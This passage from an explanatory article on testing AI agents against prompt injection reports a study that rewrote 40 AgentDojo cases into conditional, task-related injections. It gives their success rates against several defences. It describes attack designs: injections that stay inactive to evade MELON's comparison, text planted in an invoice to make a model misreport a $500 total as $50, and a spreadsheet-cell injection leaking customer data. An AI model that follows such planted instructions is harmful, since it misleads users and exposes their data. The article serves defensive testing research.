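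The labels involve judgement. In one AgentDojo case, the user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the planted text contains an instruction to make a different bank transfer that would reveal which music service the user subscribes to. The human annotators labelled the injection unrelated to the user's task, but GPT-5.6 Luna, one of four models tested as automatic annotators, labelled it related because both involve a payment. Chang and colleagues suggest that application developers define such boundaries for their own products, so part of the test would again depend on knowledge the model provider doesn't have.

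### Forty cases, rewritten

To see whether the gaps matter, the researchers took all 40 user tasks from AgentDojo's office scenario and paired each with a randomly chosen attack. They had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite the cases so that each injection was conditional, related to the user's task, and aimed only at changing content. An automatic check accepted 35 rewrites on the first attempt and the other five by the third.

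They ran both versions on GPT-5.6 Luna, alone and with four defences, and on SecAlign, a model that Meta trained to resist injections. None of the original attacks succeeded in any set-up. The rewritten ones did better:

| Set-up | How the defence works | Successful rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Luna alone | None added | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
| CaMeL | Separates the plan from untrusted data and checks tool calls | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
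| MELON | Compares the agent's behaviour with and without the user's real task | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| DeBERTa detector | Small classifier looks for injections | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| PromptArmor | Language model finds and removes injections | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| SecAlign 70B | Separate model with special training | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |

MELON's result fits the theory, because MELON relies on an injection acting the same way when the user's task is masked, and a conditional injection can stay inactive during that comparison. But MELON and no defence differed by only one case, so there is no reason to think MELON made Luna less safe. The sample is also too small to rank CaMeL confidently above the two filters.

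Under attack, the agent completed 90% of the users' tasks when defended by PromptArmor, 40% with the DeBERTa detector and 27.5% with CaMeL. PromptArmor and the DeBERTa detector let through the same number of attacks.

The result calls for caution for two reasons. The researchers picked Luna partly because no original attack worked on it, so its score could only get worse. They also changed three properties at once and allowed the rewriting model to alter the user's task, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. It does show that the original zero applied only to those 40 attacks, since the rewritten attacks raised the rate to 17.5% with the same model and application.

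### Which of the differences survive

The difference in victim is the least useful for dividing tests because it doesn't match the boundary between model and application. It separates harmful attacks from harmless ones, and attacks on one's own session from attacks on someone else's. But the email that added a joke to Ana's summary exploited the same model weakness as the one that leaked her appointment. This difference is, however, a good guide to which findings to fix first.

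Ownership doesn't follow the types of attack either, since Microsoft and Google build both models and applications. Where the owners are separate, each needs the other, because the provider can retrain the model and the builder knows which senders are trusted and what users ask for. The study by Chang and colleagues suggests that the builder's role is larger than the usual argument implies, because that knowledge can determine whether a sentence is an attack. This applies much less to jailbreaks, which the study doesn't cover, because a provider can usually judge a request for a nerve agent recipe without knowing anything about Ana's mailbox.

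An application test can still give a yes-or-no result, rather than a rate, if testers take the model out of it. A complete attack like EchoLeak succeeds at some rate because it involves a model. But a tester can write the model's answer by hand, include an image with an outside address, and check whether the browser requests the image. OWASP's suggestion to test filters with handwritten examples works on the same principle. A rate for the model means little without a description of the attacks, as the two sets of 40 cases show.

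Nobody can patch a model's tendency to follow planted text, but a builder can often patch the route by which it does harm. This doesn't work when the harm is in what the model tells the user. In another of the study's examples, an invoice for $500 contains an instruction to report the total as $50. The user asked for a summary and gets one, so the application has no forbidden action to block. It could check the total against another record if it has one. Otherwise the user depends on the model to ignore the instruction, and a test of the application's permissions would miss the problem.

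The argument from difference in cause holds up best, provided that testers apply it to individual weaknesses rather than whole attacks. In the Terminal case, the model had learned to follow instructions in a spreadsheet cell, while Terminal's response to the control characters came from ordinary code. A tester could have found these weaknesses separately, the first by planting harmless instructions in spreadsheets and the second by sending control characters to Terminal without a model. Only testing the two together would have shown that a question about one customer could expose the other customers' data.
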